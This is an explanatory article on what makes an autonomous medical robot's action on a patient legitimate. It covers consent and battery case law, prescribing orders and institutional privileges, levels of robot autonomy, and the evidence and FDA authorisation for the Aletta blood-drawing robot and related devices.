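# When may a medical robot act on a patient? Consent, prescription, institutional authority and the duties of staff

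## What makes a robot's action on a patient legitimate?

An autonomous medical robot carries out a physical procedure on a patient without a human operating the controls, choosing its own movements or settings within set limits. Most surgical robots in use only reproduce or steady the movements of a surgeon who keeps control throughout, but a few newer machines, such as the blood-drawing robot Aletta, put a needle into a person by themselves. Engineers and device regulators mainly ask whether such machines work. Whether a machine may act on a particular person at a particular moment is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the patient has agreed to, what a clinician has ordered, and what the hospital allows its staff to do.

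Suppose a robot at a bedside receives a request to start an intravenous antibiotic, and it can find a vein, place the cannula and set the pump as well as any nurse on the ward. A nurse with the same request would still check several things before touching the patient.

Whether a robot's action is legitimate depends partly on who is in the bed. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026 at the US hospitals it accredits, call for at least two identifiers, such as a medical record number and a telephone number. The room number does not count, so a robot cannot identify a patient just by driving to the right bed. For invasive procedures, the goals also call for a check of documents beforehand, including the signed consent form, and a "time-out", a pause immediately before the start in which the team agrees on the patient, the site and the procedure.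 Whoever performs the procedure has to take part in the time-out, and this requirement is awkward to apply to a machine.

The nurse would also want the patient's agreement. According to LSU Law's *Defining Consent*, consent historically meant only getting permission before treatment. Informed consent, a later and wider idea, requires that the patient first receive enough information to weigh the risks, benefits and alternatives. Both require capacity, the ability to make the decision. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Any one of these inabilities is enough. A surrogate, someone with the legal right to decide for the patient, may then have to do so.

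A drug infusion also needs an order, which is a clinician's recorded instruction to give a named patient a specified treatment. The eCFR's *42 CFR 482.23*, a US federal rule for hospitals that take part in the Medicare insurance programme, requires staff to give drugs in accordance with the law, the orders of the practitioner responsible for the patient, and accepted standards of practice. An earlier printing, the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.23* (2012), contains two further conditions. A practitioner with authority under state law must document and sign the order, except for some vaccines, and "nursing or other personnel" must give the drug or supervise its administration. This wording arguably allows a machine to give the drug under a nurse's supervision, though the drafters almost certainly did not have machines in mind.

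Last, the nurse would have to know that giving this drug by this route is within a nurse's authority on this ward. The Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) records that US regulators dropped a special training requirement for non-physicians who give intravenous medicines, who instead act under state law and the hospital's approved medical staff policies. Doctors get local permission through clinical privileges. UTMB's *Privileges Policy Term Definition*, from a Texas medical university, describes how a health care organisation authorises a practitioner to provide a specific scope of services after evaluating that person's credentials and performance. A fully licensed surgeon may therefore have no privileges at a neighbouring hospital. A robot has neither a licence nor privileges. The eCFR's *§ 60.3 Definitions*,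 part of the US rules on reporting malpractice and discipline, reserves privileges for a "practitioner", defined as an individual with a licence or other authorisation from a state. The robot's authority has to come from people and an institution that can grant it, and schemes that authorise a robot at one named site try to make that grant explicit.

### Why skill and a good result are not enough

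None of the items on the nurse's list is about dexterity. In common-law countries, intentionally touching someone without consent is battery if the touch is harmful or offends a reasonable sense of dignity. Battery is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, and doctors have no general exemption.

Lawyers usually trace the medical version of this principle to the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether but said there must be no operation. Surgeons removed a fibroid tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo classed the wrong as trespass, not merely negligence. He wrote that, except in emergencies, "a surgeon who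 performs an operation without his patient's consent, commits an assault".

The case is a weaker authority than its fame suggests. The treatment did not go well, but Schloendorff lost because she had sued the hospital, and the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for the acts of independent physicians. The judges had to assume for the appeal that her account was true, "even if improbable". Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, examined the hospital's archive and concluded that her account was almost certainly true, and that officials who knew this fought the claim anyway.

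Schloendorff said she repeatedly told the night nurse that there was to be no operation. She also told the physician who gave the gas, and he replied that his duty was to give the gas and nothing more. The operation went ahead anyway. A robot that performs a single step is in roughly the same position as that physician.

The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) is the better authority for a treatment that succeeded. In June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to hospital, unconscious and bleeding heavily after a head-on collision. A nurse found a card in her purse, signed but neither dated nor witnessed, which said that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew of the card but judged that she needed blood to preserve her life. He gave the transfusions himself and continued after her daughter arrived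 and objected. Malette made a very good recovery. The trial judge found Shulman's care competent and conscientious and accepted that it may well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery. The appeal court upheld the award, reasoning that a doctor who proceeds without informed consent is liable even if the procedure was "performed with a high degree of skill and actually benefitted the ...".

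Put a flawless robot in Shulman's place and that reasoning stands. His skill was never in dispute.

Consent has several moral justifications, and a better operator would weaken some of them more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven: protection, autonomy, prevention of abusive conduct, trust, self-ownership, non-domination and personal integrity. Protection is the simplest. Consent protects patients from neglectful or overconfident clinicians, so on this argument alone, patients would need less protection from a machine that erred less often. The arguments from autonomy and self-ownership do not weaken in the same way. People exercise autonomy as much when they choose badly as when they choose well, and a right to decide would not be worth much if it lapsed whenever an expert knew better.

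### Capability, permission and order

Three questions about the infusion each need their own evidence: whether the robot can do it safely, whether this patient has allowed it, and whether someone with authority has ordered it. The robot may be safe and the order valid, but the patient may have refused. The patient may have agreed to an antibiotic when the only order on file is for a different drug. Or the patient and doctor may both want the infusion, but the robot may miss the vein too often to be allowed to try.

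Device approval helps answer only the question about safety. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) point out in *Medical robotics* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. Its clearance of an infusion robot would concern the machine's intended use in general and would not settle whether the robot may act on a particular patient.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, that a patient's consent, preferences, movement and tolerance determine whether a technically feasible action is clinically appropriate. This is partly right, but it treats permission as part of clinical judgment, when an action can be clinically appropriate without the patient's permission. Malette's transfusion was clinically appropriate by the standards of the profession, but she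 had refused it.

### Levels of autonomy

How much of this a robot has to establish for itself depends on how much of the work people have handed over to it. Yang and colleagues proposed six levels to describe this handover, modelled on those already used for road vehicles.

| Level | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A tele-operated surgical robot that scales the surgeon's hand movements |
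| 1, robot assistance | The human has continuous control; the robot guides or supports | A surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", which constrain how the tool can move |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task; the robot performs it | The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, then watches the robot sew |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself |
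| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robotic surgeon, which in 2017 Yang and colleagues assigned to science fiction |

Most FDA-cleared surgical robots are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) placed 42 of the 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 that they examined at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher.

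The labels are less firm than they look in the table, because sources classify similar machines differently. Lee and colleagues place a robot that mills bone to a surgeon's approved plan at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places the same kind of milling at Level 4. *Surgery 4.0* also places tele-manipulation at Level 1, whereas Yang and colleagues place it at Level 0. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) called for universal standards for these levels, so that hospitals and courts could tell more easily who is responsible. Without such standards, a hospital policy that allowed "Level 3 and below" would mean different things to different readers.

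The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, gives a finer description in *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report numbered IEC/TR 60601-4-1 that offers manufacturers non-binding guidance. Its working group started from an existing robotics standard, ISO 8373, which defined autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. The group recognised that this definition might need refining, and the report describes a machine's degree of autonomy through four functions: monitor, generate, select and execute. (It also reserves "autonomous" for full autonomy, a stricter usage than that of most writers on medical robots.) In the infusion, someone or something has to watch the patient, the vein and the pump (monitor), work out the possible sites, doses and rates (generate), choose among them (select),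 and insert the cannula and start the flow (execute).

It is tempting to boil the four functions down to a number. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) describes a method by Attanasio and colleagues, who score each function from 0, fully manual, to 1, fully autonomous, and take the normed sum. If norming means dividing by four, the level is

(generate + select + execute + monitor) / 4.

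If a doctor works out and chooses the dose and a robot then places the cannula and watches the drip, the robot scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If software works out and chooses the dose and a nurse then places the cannula and watches the drip, the software also scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Yet the two machines need quite different authority. Because the robot touches the patient, it needs the patient's consent to the touching and an order that a prescriber has already written. The software does the prescriber's job, although it touches nobody.

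### Who must hold authority at the moment of action

At Levels 0 and 1, a clinician controls the instrument throughout. That clinician knows that the patient has agreed and that the order stands, and can stop when the patient says stop. At Level 2, a person only starts the task and watches the robot carry it out. Consent and the order must be in place when that person gives the command to start, and a supervisor, the trained staff member who watches the robot, must be able to halt the task partway.

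Level 3 is harder because a clinician approves a strategy but may not be watching closely when the robot carries it out. In the meantime, the patient may have had second thoughts or the doctor may have cancelled the drug. An authorisation check is therefore needed close to the moment of contact, to confirm that consent, the order, institutional authority and the patient's identity are all in place. The robot may be the only one at the bedside available to run this check, in which case information a nurse would simply know has to be in a machine-readable record.

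Designers have so far mostly avoided the difficulty by leaving the choice to a clinician. According to Lee and colleagues, current Level 2 and Level 3 surgical robots require the surgeon to review the automated actions and decide which should run. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) adopt the same division for an AI assistant at Levels 2 to 3 in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*. Their robot would generate options, monitor the tissue, execute small movements and make limited low-level choices within preapproved bounds. The surgeon would select the task and could override or stop the robot at any time. Lee and colleagues doubt that leaving the burden on the surgeon will be enough for more autonomous machines.

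Their doubt is well founded, because at higher levels of autonomy the robot begins to make the medical decision. Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, is also practising medicine. They suggest that the FDA might certify the safety of the design while the medical establishment licenses the robot, much as it licenses human surgeons. A licensed robot would still need the patient's consent, as a human surgeon does.

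A robot's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure. One of their three Level 3 robots harvests hair follicles, and a Level 2 robot with the wrong drug in its pump could do far more harm.

### The objection from delay

These checks take time, and the delay can hurt patients. The IEC lists faster reaction among the reasons for giving medical equipment more autonomy, along with more consistent procedures and a possible reduction in overall risk. A robot that waits for a signature loses some of these benefits. Suppose a patient has a fast-moving infection and would consent if asked, but the doctor is busy on another ward. The robot is ready and can do the job well, so every minute of checking delays care for the patient the checks are meant to serve. Across a large hospital, such delays could lead to deaths.

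The first reply is that a patient's right to refuse has never depended on the operator's skill. In *Malette* the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a competent adult may generally reject a treatment even at the risk of death, and even when the whole medical profession thinks the choice is mistaken. Shulman's honest and perhaps justified belief that the blood was necessary did not relieve him of liability. A better robot gives patients a better reason to agree, but their consent is still required. Asking a patient who is awake takes little time, and the law already makes an exception for patients who cannot answer in an emergency.

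This reply supports only the requirement for consent. It does not explain why a willing patient should wait for a doctor's signature, since nobody's right to refuse is at stake there. The case for requiring a doctor's order rests on safety, because a patient can agree to the wrong drug and will seldom spot an interaction that a prescriber would look for. That case should therefore be judged by evidence about safety. A standing order is an instruction approved in advance for every patient who meets stated criteria. If it protects patients as well as an individual signature does and gets the antibiotic started sooner, the objection succeeds on that point.

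## What can robots already do to patients without a human hand on the controls?

On 19 August 2026, the US FDA authorised Aletta, a robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, to take blood from the arms of adults in outpatient settings with nobody holding the needle. Other machines have cut bone, aimed radiation or adjusted insulin with similar independence for years. Aletta is the closest of them to the robot with the antibiotic infusion, because it finds a vein and punctures it.

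### How Aletta draws blood

A phlebotomist, a worker trained to take blood, starts each session. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), a summary for clinicians, this supervisor loads a cartridge of labelled tubes in the order in which the machine should fill them. The machine guides the patient to position an arm, and then either the patient or the supervisor presses a button. (Whether a patient who presses it has thereby consented is a separate question.)

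The device then searches for a vein. It uses near-infrared light to model the arm and find a starting position for the ultrasound probe (Giesen, 2026, *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device*). Near-infrared light alone would miss deeper veins, so the device uses ultrasound to measure each vein's depth, diameter and direction. It then distinguishes veins from arteries with Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow. The device sprays disinfectant onto the skin throughout the scan.

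If Aletta finds a vein that meets its criteria for size, depth and orientation, it tightens a tourniquet and inserts the needle, aiming for the middle of the vein. It fills the tubes, turns them over to mix the contents, disposes of the needle and puts on a bandage. A draw takes about two and a half minutes. The supervisor checks that the tubes are in the right order and full enough, and responds to any alerts.

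If Aletta finds no suitable vein, it does not attempt the draw, and a phlebotomist takes over. According to the FDA, the needle detaches and the draw ends if the patient moves too much, and sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor when they detect other unsafe conditions. The FDA describes only physical conditions. A patient who changed their mind could presumably end the draw by pulling their arm away, but a cancelled blood test would not trigger any of the safeguards the agency describes.

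One supervisor may oversee up to three devices. Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer, compares this to self-service tills in a supermarket. The authorisation does not settle whether one person can watch three patients well enough.

Aletta chooses where the needle goes without a human approving the choice, but it does not decide whether to take blood or which tests to run. Patients in its Dutch trial arrived with a test requisition, so a clinician had already made those decisions.

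Drawing blood is a procedure on a patient but not a treatment. The needle breaks the skin and can cause pain, bruising or fainting, so the law on touching without consent applies in full. But the machine puts no drug into the body, and if it fails, a phlebotomist can usually try again a few minutes later. Aletta's record therefore provides good evidence about finding veins but little about the rest of an infusion.

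### The Dutch trial and its two success rates

Most of the public evidence comes from ADOPT, a trial Vitestro ran in 2025 in outpatient departments at Amsterdam University Medical Center, St. Antonius Hospital and OLVG Lab in the Netherlands. The machine screened 1,743 patients, found no suitable vein in 110 and attempted a blood draw on the other 1,633. The first attempt succeeded in 94.5% of those 1,633 patients, or 88.5% of everyone screened.

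Both percentages count the same successes, roughly 1,543 of them. The first divides by the patients who received a needle and the second by all the patients who put an arm in the machine:

(1,633 / 1,743) × 0.945 = 0.937 × 0.945 = 0.885.

A laboratory manager planning a rota should use the lower figure, because about 200 of the 1,743 patients did not have blood drawn successfully on the robot's first attempt. The higher figure is more relevant to a patient whose vein the machine has just found.

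The higher figure also depends on how readily the robot turns patients away. If engineers tightened the criteria so that Aletta turned away 500 patients and succeeded with 98% of the remaining 1,243, its advertised rate would rise, but the share of all patients it served would fall to about 70%. It is still right for a robot to turn away a patient with no usable vein, because this spares the patient a failed puncture, but these refusals have to be reported alongside the success rate.

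This matters when comparing the machine with people. Epocrates reports that published first-attempt success rates for trained US phlebotomists run from 93% to 97%, and 94.5% falls inside that range. But the trial had no human comparison group, and the published studies may have included patients whom the machine would have turned away. The problem is worst for patients who described their own veins as difficult. Aletta succeeded with 92.7% of them, compared with 75% to 85% for manual draws in patients with difficult veins, but the 92.7% leaves out anyone in whom the machine found no vein, and those are probably the hardest cases.

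Some people may never have reached the screening stage, because a 2024 version of the trial's registration, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)*, lists extensive scarring, bruising or tattoos at the crease of the elbow among the reasons for exclusion, unless the other arm was suitable.

Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, or about ten patients. All were mild, and most were vasovagal reactions, the fainting response that needles provoke in some people. The trial was too small to show much about rare injuries. When no serious event occurs in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Here that is 3/1,633, or roughly one in 540, which would be far too high for a procedure as common as a blood draw.

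Policy Circle's *Robotic blood draw devices raise questions on consent* reports that Vitestro funded the study, that several authors were employees or held equity, and that the company took a direct part in designing the study, selecting patients, interpreting the results and preparing the manuscript. Giesen designed the trial and is the paper's lead author. In July 2025 Albert named Mayo Clinic as one of the sites for the US study, and MedTech Dive lists Mayo Clinic among the investors in Vitestro's $70 million funding round of March 2026. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but an independent trial with phlebotomists working alongside the machine would be more useful than another trial like Vitestro's.

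The FDA relied on clinical data that are not yet published. Its announcement describes Aletta's success rates as comparable to or better than those of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". That measure excludes patients on whom the robot does not attempt a stick, so it is more flattering than a rate that counts all patients. Patient Care Online (2026) notes that the announcement alone does not let readers assess the size or precision of the difference.

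A different machine in Shanghai produced a very similar result. The review *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports a puncture success rate of 94.3%, based on the records of 6,255 patients who had consented to a robotic draw. The underlying study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), also lists the robot's manufacturer among its authors' affiliations. Similar figures from two makers in two countries make it more believable that robots can draw blood about as well as people, at least from the patients they accept.

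### Machines that deliver treatment

Aletta is new as a blood-drawing machine, but other machines were already treating patients with no hand on the controls. These machines differ in how much a person decides beforehand.

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump worn on the body. The FDA approved the first "hybrid closed-loop" system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. In a typical system, the prescriber sets the patient's background insulin rates and the ratios for meals and corrections, and the patient enters the carbohydrates in each meal. Every few minutes, the software reads the glucose level, predicts how it will change, and raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. Some systems also give extra correction doses automatically. A later device, the iLet, needs little more than the patient's weight to start, and works out the doses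 while it runs.

The evidence for these systems is stronger than the evidence for Aletta in one respect, because researchers have tested them against ordinary care in randomised trials. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes (Brown et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019), those using a closed-loop system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%.

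Robotic radiotherapy gives the machine less to decide. In the CyberKnife system, a robotic arm carries a compact radiation source around the patient. A radiation oncologist outlines the tumour and the organs to avoid, and prescribes the dose. Planning software calculates the beams, and clinicians approve the plan. During treatment the machine takes X-ray images, compares them with the planning scan and corrects its aim. For a tumour that moves with breathing, it follows markers on the chest, predicts where the tumour will be and moves the arm to match. These corrections do not change the target or the total dose set by the oncologist. Staff watch from outside the room and can stop the beam.

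A bone-cutting robot makes even fewer decisions. Surgeons first used ROBODOC on a person in 1992, to hollow out a thigh bone for a hip implant. Its successor, TSolution One, does similar work in knee replacement. The surgeon chooses the implant and its position on a three-dimensional model made from a scan. During the operation, the surgeon opens the joint, fixes the leg in place and touches points on the bone with a probe so that the robot can match the bone to the model. The robot then mills the planned shape by itself, and pauses if the bone shifts. With other orthopaedic robots, such as Mako, the surgeon holds the saw and the robot only keeps it within the planned boundary.

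| Machine | What a person fixes beforehand | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Aletta | That blood is needed, which tests, the tubes and their order | Whether a vein is suitable, where the needle goes, when to stop |
| Automated insulin delivery | Initial settings, and usually the size of each meal | How much insulin to give, every few minutes |
| Robotic radiotherapy | The target, the dose and the approved beam plan | Small corrections of aim as the patient moves or breathes |
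| Bone-cutting robot | The implant, its position and the shape to cut | Execution of the cutting path, and when to pause |

The insulin pump has the most freedom over treatment in this group, and it is the one patients wear at home with no clinician present. People accept this partly because the pump adjusts doses in small, frequent steps. It can follow a slightly wrong dose with a correction five minutes later, and alarms warn the wearer when glucose drifts too far. For irreversible steps, such as cutting bone, clinicians have so far approved the plan before the machine carries it out.

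The insulin pump is the more useful comparison for a robot giving an antibiotic at the bedside. The prescriber authorises a method for choosing doses for one named patient, and the pump follows that method without needing a signature for each adjustment. A hospital robot could in principle work under the same kind of order.

### Surgery on soft tissue

Robots are well suited to operating on bone because bone is rigid and, once fixed in place, stays where the scan showed it. Soft tissue stretches, slips and bleeds, so a robot can't simply follow a path planned the day before.

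The best-known attempt to deal with this is SRT-H, which a team at Johns Hopkins University and its collaborators described in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. The researchers trained it on recordings of people performing the steps of gallbladder removal on pig tissue. Its upper layer uses the camera images to produce a short instruction in ordinary language, such as to grasp a duct or to shift an arm slightly after a poor grip. Its lower layer turns that instruction into instrument movements. The system can recover from its own mistakes because the upper layer can issue a correction and try again.

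The team tested SRT-H on one 17-step stage of the operation, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. The robot completed this stage on all eight gallbladders without human intervention.

Those gallbladders were outside the body, so they did not move with breathing, and a cut artery could not flood the camera's view with blood. There were also only eight of them. By the same kind of calculation as for the Dutch trial, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. SRT-H shows that a learned system can carry out a long, delicate sequence on tissue that varies from one specimen to the next, but the experiment could not measure how often it would injure a living patient.

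Earlier, in 2022, another Johns Hopkins team reported that its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot had sewn together the cut ends of intestine in live pigs by keyhole surgery. The robot planned the stitches and placed them after a human operator approved the plan.

The clearest cases of robots operating autonomously on living people have involved teeth and bone. In 2017 a robot in Xi'an, China, fitted two dental implants in a woman's jaw while medical staff stood by. In 2024 the American company Perceptive announced that its robot had prepared a patient's tooth for a crown. Both machines worked from a scan of hard tissue, so they resemble ROBODOC more than SRT-H.

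### What the FDA authorised, and what it left to hospitals

Vitestro brought Aletta to the US market through the FDA's De Novo pathway. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes this as a route for a novel device with no legally marketed predicate, meaning no earlier device of the same type for comparison. Federal regulations in the eCFR require the applicant to summarise the probable health risks and propose a way to reduce them.

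The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and put Aletta in the middle one, class II. This class is for devices that need more than the "general controls" that apply to all devices, and that the agency knows enough about to write "special controls", which are conditions every device of that type must meet (Federal Register, 2026, in an order on an unrelated device). For robotic blood collection, the special controls cover labelling, performance testing and clinical testing. Another manufacturer can now use the simpler 510(k) route by showing that its robot is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the same controls.

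The new device type, listed in FDA's *TPLC* database under regulation number 880.6975, covers robotic systems that assist with finding the vessel, targeting it or inserting the needle. According to the entry, such a device "may perform its functions in an automated or autonomous manner". A machine that only locates the vein could therefore share a category with one that performs all three steps. A hospital would have to read the device's labelling to learn how much the robot does alone.

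De Novo authorisation establishes a reasonable assurance that this type of machine is safe and effective for a stated use, provided that it meets the special controls. Shroff (2026), in *Aletta brings autonomous robotics into routine blood collection*, calls Aletta's stated use "deliberately narrow". It does not cover children or hospital inpatients, and it requires trained supervision. The special controls bind manufacturers, and the patient's consent and the order for the test are separate matters.

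Rules of this kind are not yet in place for more advanced robots. In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit. Its topics include delay in the controls, control of instrument movement, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for changes, including limits on the cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements concern authority as well as safety, because a robot that accepts an intruder's commands is acting for someone with no right to give them. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities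 for the 2027 fiscal year.

The agency then held a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 about robots that act autonomously or that a clinician operates from a distance. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience, to help it better judge benefits and risks. The workshop set no new requirements. By then the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

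Recent FDA pages may also refer to "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies now use these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name does not make a device any more capable or independent.

Policy Circle argues that hospitals that want to use Aletta should tell patients that a machine will make the puncture, what the supervisor does and what happens if the machine stops, and should offer a conventional blood draw where practicable. It also calls for protocols that divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the hospital and the supervisor. Giesen agrees that patients should always have a choice. Of the trial patients surveyed, 18% said they would prefer a person next time.

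Hospitals also have to make sure that the right person is in the chair. The steps in the FDA's account don't include checking the patient's identity, and the supervisor supplies the labelled tubes. If the supervisor loads a cartridge meant for the patient at the next machine and nobody notices, Aletta could draw the blood perfectly and the laboratory would still report the results under the wrong name.

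## What counts as evidence that a patient has consented?

A robot can act on a patient's consent only if it has some evidence of that consent, and what the evidence must show depends on what consent consists of. Lawyers and ethicists usually name four elements: the patient has capacity, has received the relevant information, decides voluntarily, and agrees to a specific act. All four appear in Opinion 2.1.1 of the *Code of Medical Ethics* of the American Medical Association (AMA). Under this opinion, physicians should assess whether the patient can make "an independent, voluntary decision", explain the proposed intervention and its alternatives, and document both the conversation and the decision. On this account, the patient consents through the conversation, and the paperwork only records it.

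### Which elements a machine can observe

The specific act is the easiest element of consent for a machine to check. If the record names a drug, a route and a date, software can compare them with what the robot is about to do, and will do so more reliably than a tired nurse.

It is harder to show that a patient was informed. A tablet can log that the patient opened a leaflet, which version it was and how long the page stayed on the screen, but this proves only that the leaflet was delivered. A short quiz afterwards would give a little evidence of whether the patient understood it.

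To assess capacity, a robot could test some of the abilities listed in the Mental Capacity Act. It could ask the same question twice, ten minutes apart, to check whether the patient retains the answer, and it can hear whether the patient communicates a choice. These checks don't establish whether the patient can use or weigh the information. Some people with severe anorexia would pass a quiz because they can repeat every fact about the danger they are in, yet they can't use those facts in deciding whether to accept food.

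Sensors can detect almost nothing about whether a patient's consent is voluntary. A relative may have pressured the patient the night before, or someone may have remarked that the doctor would be disappointed. Staff who suspect this usually ask the relative to step outside and then ask the patient again. A robot therefore cannot certify capacity or voluntariness, but it can check that a named, competent person assessed both, and when.

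### What a signature proves

A signature on a consent form does not by itself show that the patient has consented. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information", and still less by routinely demanding a signature.

Research on patients supports the judges. In 1980 Cassileth and colleagues, in *Informed Consent: Why Are Its Goals Imperfectly Realized?*, questioned 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms for treatment. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the procedure, only 55% could name even one major risk, and only 40% had read the form carefully. Falagas and colleagues reviewed later work in *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?* (2009). Surgical patients' overall understanding was adequate in six of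 the 21 studies that measured it, and their understanding of risks was adequate in five of 14.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because some patients may have understood a risk and then forgotten it, and most such studies can't distinguish this from never having understood it. Still, there is no reason to expect an electronic form to do better just because it is electronic. Asking patients to repeat the information in their own words helps only a little. In a randomised trial of 575 surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals, published by Fink and colleagues in 2010, average comprehension scores were about 71% with the repetition and 68% without it.

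### What the patient has to be told about the robot

*Montgomery* also sets the UK test for what to disclose. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which raised the risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth to 9–10%, although the risk of a nerve injury to the baby's arm was only about 1 in 500. Her obstetrician testified that she did not mention the risk to the shoulders because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Montgomery's son suffered severe injuries at birth, and the court held that the obstetrician should have told her of the risk.

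Under the test, doctors must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of any reasonable "alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage.

If a robot misses the vein about as often as a nurse does when placing a cannula, a reasonable person might not care which of them does it. But a patient who asks the nurse "you'll be doing it, won't you?" has shown that the operator matters to them, so the second half of the test applies. A leaflet that is the same for every patient can satisfy at most the first half, which concerns the reasonable person.

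The phrase about variant treatments arguably covers having a nurse place the cannula instead of a robot. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that whether an alternative is reasonable depends on responsible medical opinion. On a ward where nurses place cannulas all day, a hospital would struggle to argue that placement by a nurse was not a reasonable alternative.

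*Montgomery* is a negligence case, however, so a patient who was never told about the robot would normally have to show that an injury resulted. Battery requires no injury, but English courts require less information for consent to be real. Under *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), the patient need only have understood in broad terms the nature of the procedure. Whether "nature" includes the fact that a machine performs it seems to be an open question. The nearest authority may be *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey Supreme Court case about a patient whose consent form named one urologist but who was operated on by two of his colleagues. The court held that an operation by a surgeon to whom the patient had not consented is battery, even if it goes well. If substituting another surgeon can be battery, substituting a machine probably can be too, at least when the patient expected a person.

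Under the AMA's opinion, physicians should explain the diagnosis, the nature and purpose of the intervention, and the burdens, risks and benefits of all the options, including doing nothing. The opinion does not mention who or what performs the procedure. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss a hypothetical patient who worries that a machine will do part of her operation. They hold that the surgeon must explain when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon does during them. This explanation is necessary because the word "robot" misleads people. Oswalt, in *Robotic Surgery and its Legal Implications*, notes that patients often believe robotic surgery involves no surgeon, though in most cases a surgeon controls every movement. A patient who knows this might wrongly assume that a person also controls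 Aletta's every movement.

Patients should also be told about the machine's track record. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* infers from *Montgomery* that patients facing robot-assisted surgery should probably hear about the surgeon's training, the conventional options, who else will be in the room and the plan if the team has to switch to ordinary surgery. It cites the inquest into Stephen Pettitt's death in 2015 after robot-assisted heart surgery, which heard that the lead surgeon had practised only on a simulator and had received no one-to-one training. For an autonomous machine, the counterpart of the surgeon's training is its results in similar patients. An honest summary of Aletta's results would include the patients it screens out as well as its success rate in the rest.

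Chappell and Teven would also tell patients what remains unknown, including exactly how a learned system reaches its decisions. They suggest that "true informed consent might not be possible" for a procedure without extensive clinical experience behind it. This goes too far, because volunteers in early drug trials give valid consent to unknown risks if researchers tell them that the risks are unknown.

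A patient may reasonably care whether the supervisor stands beside the chair or is watching two other machines across the room.

### Does the use of AI need its own consent?

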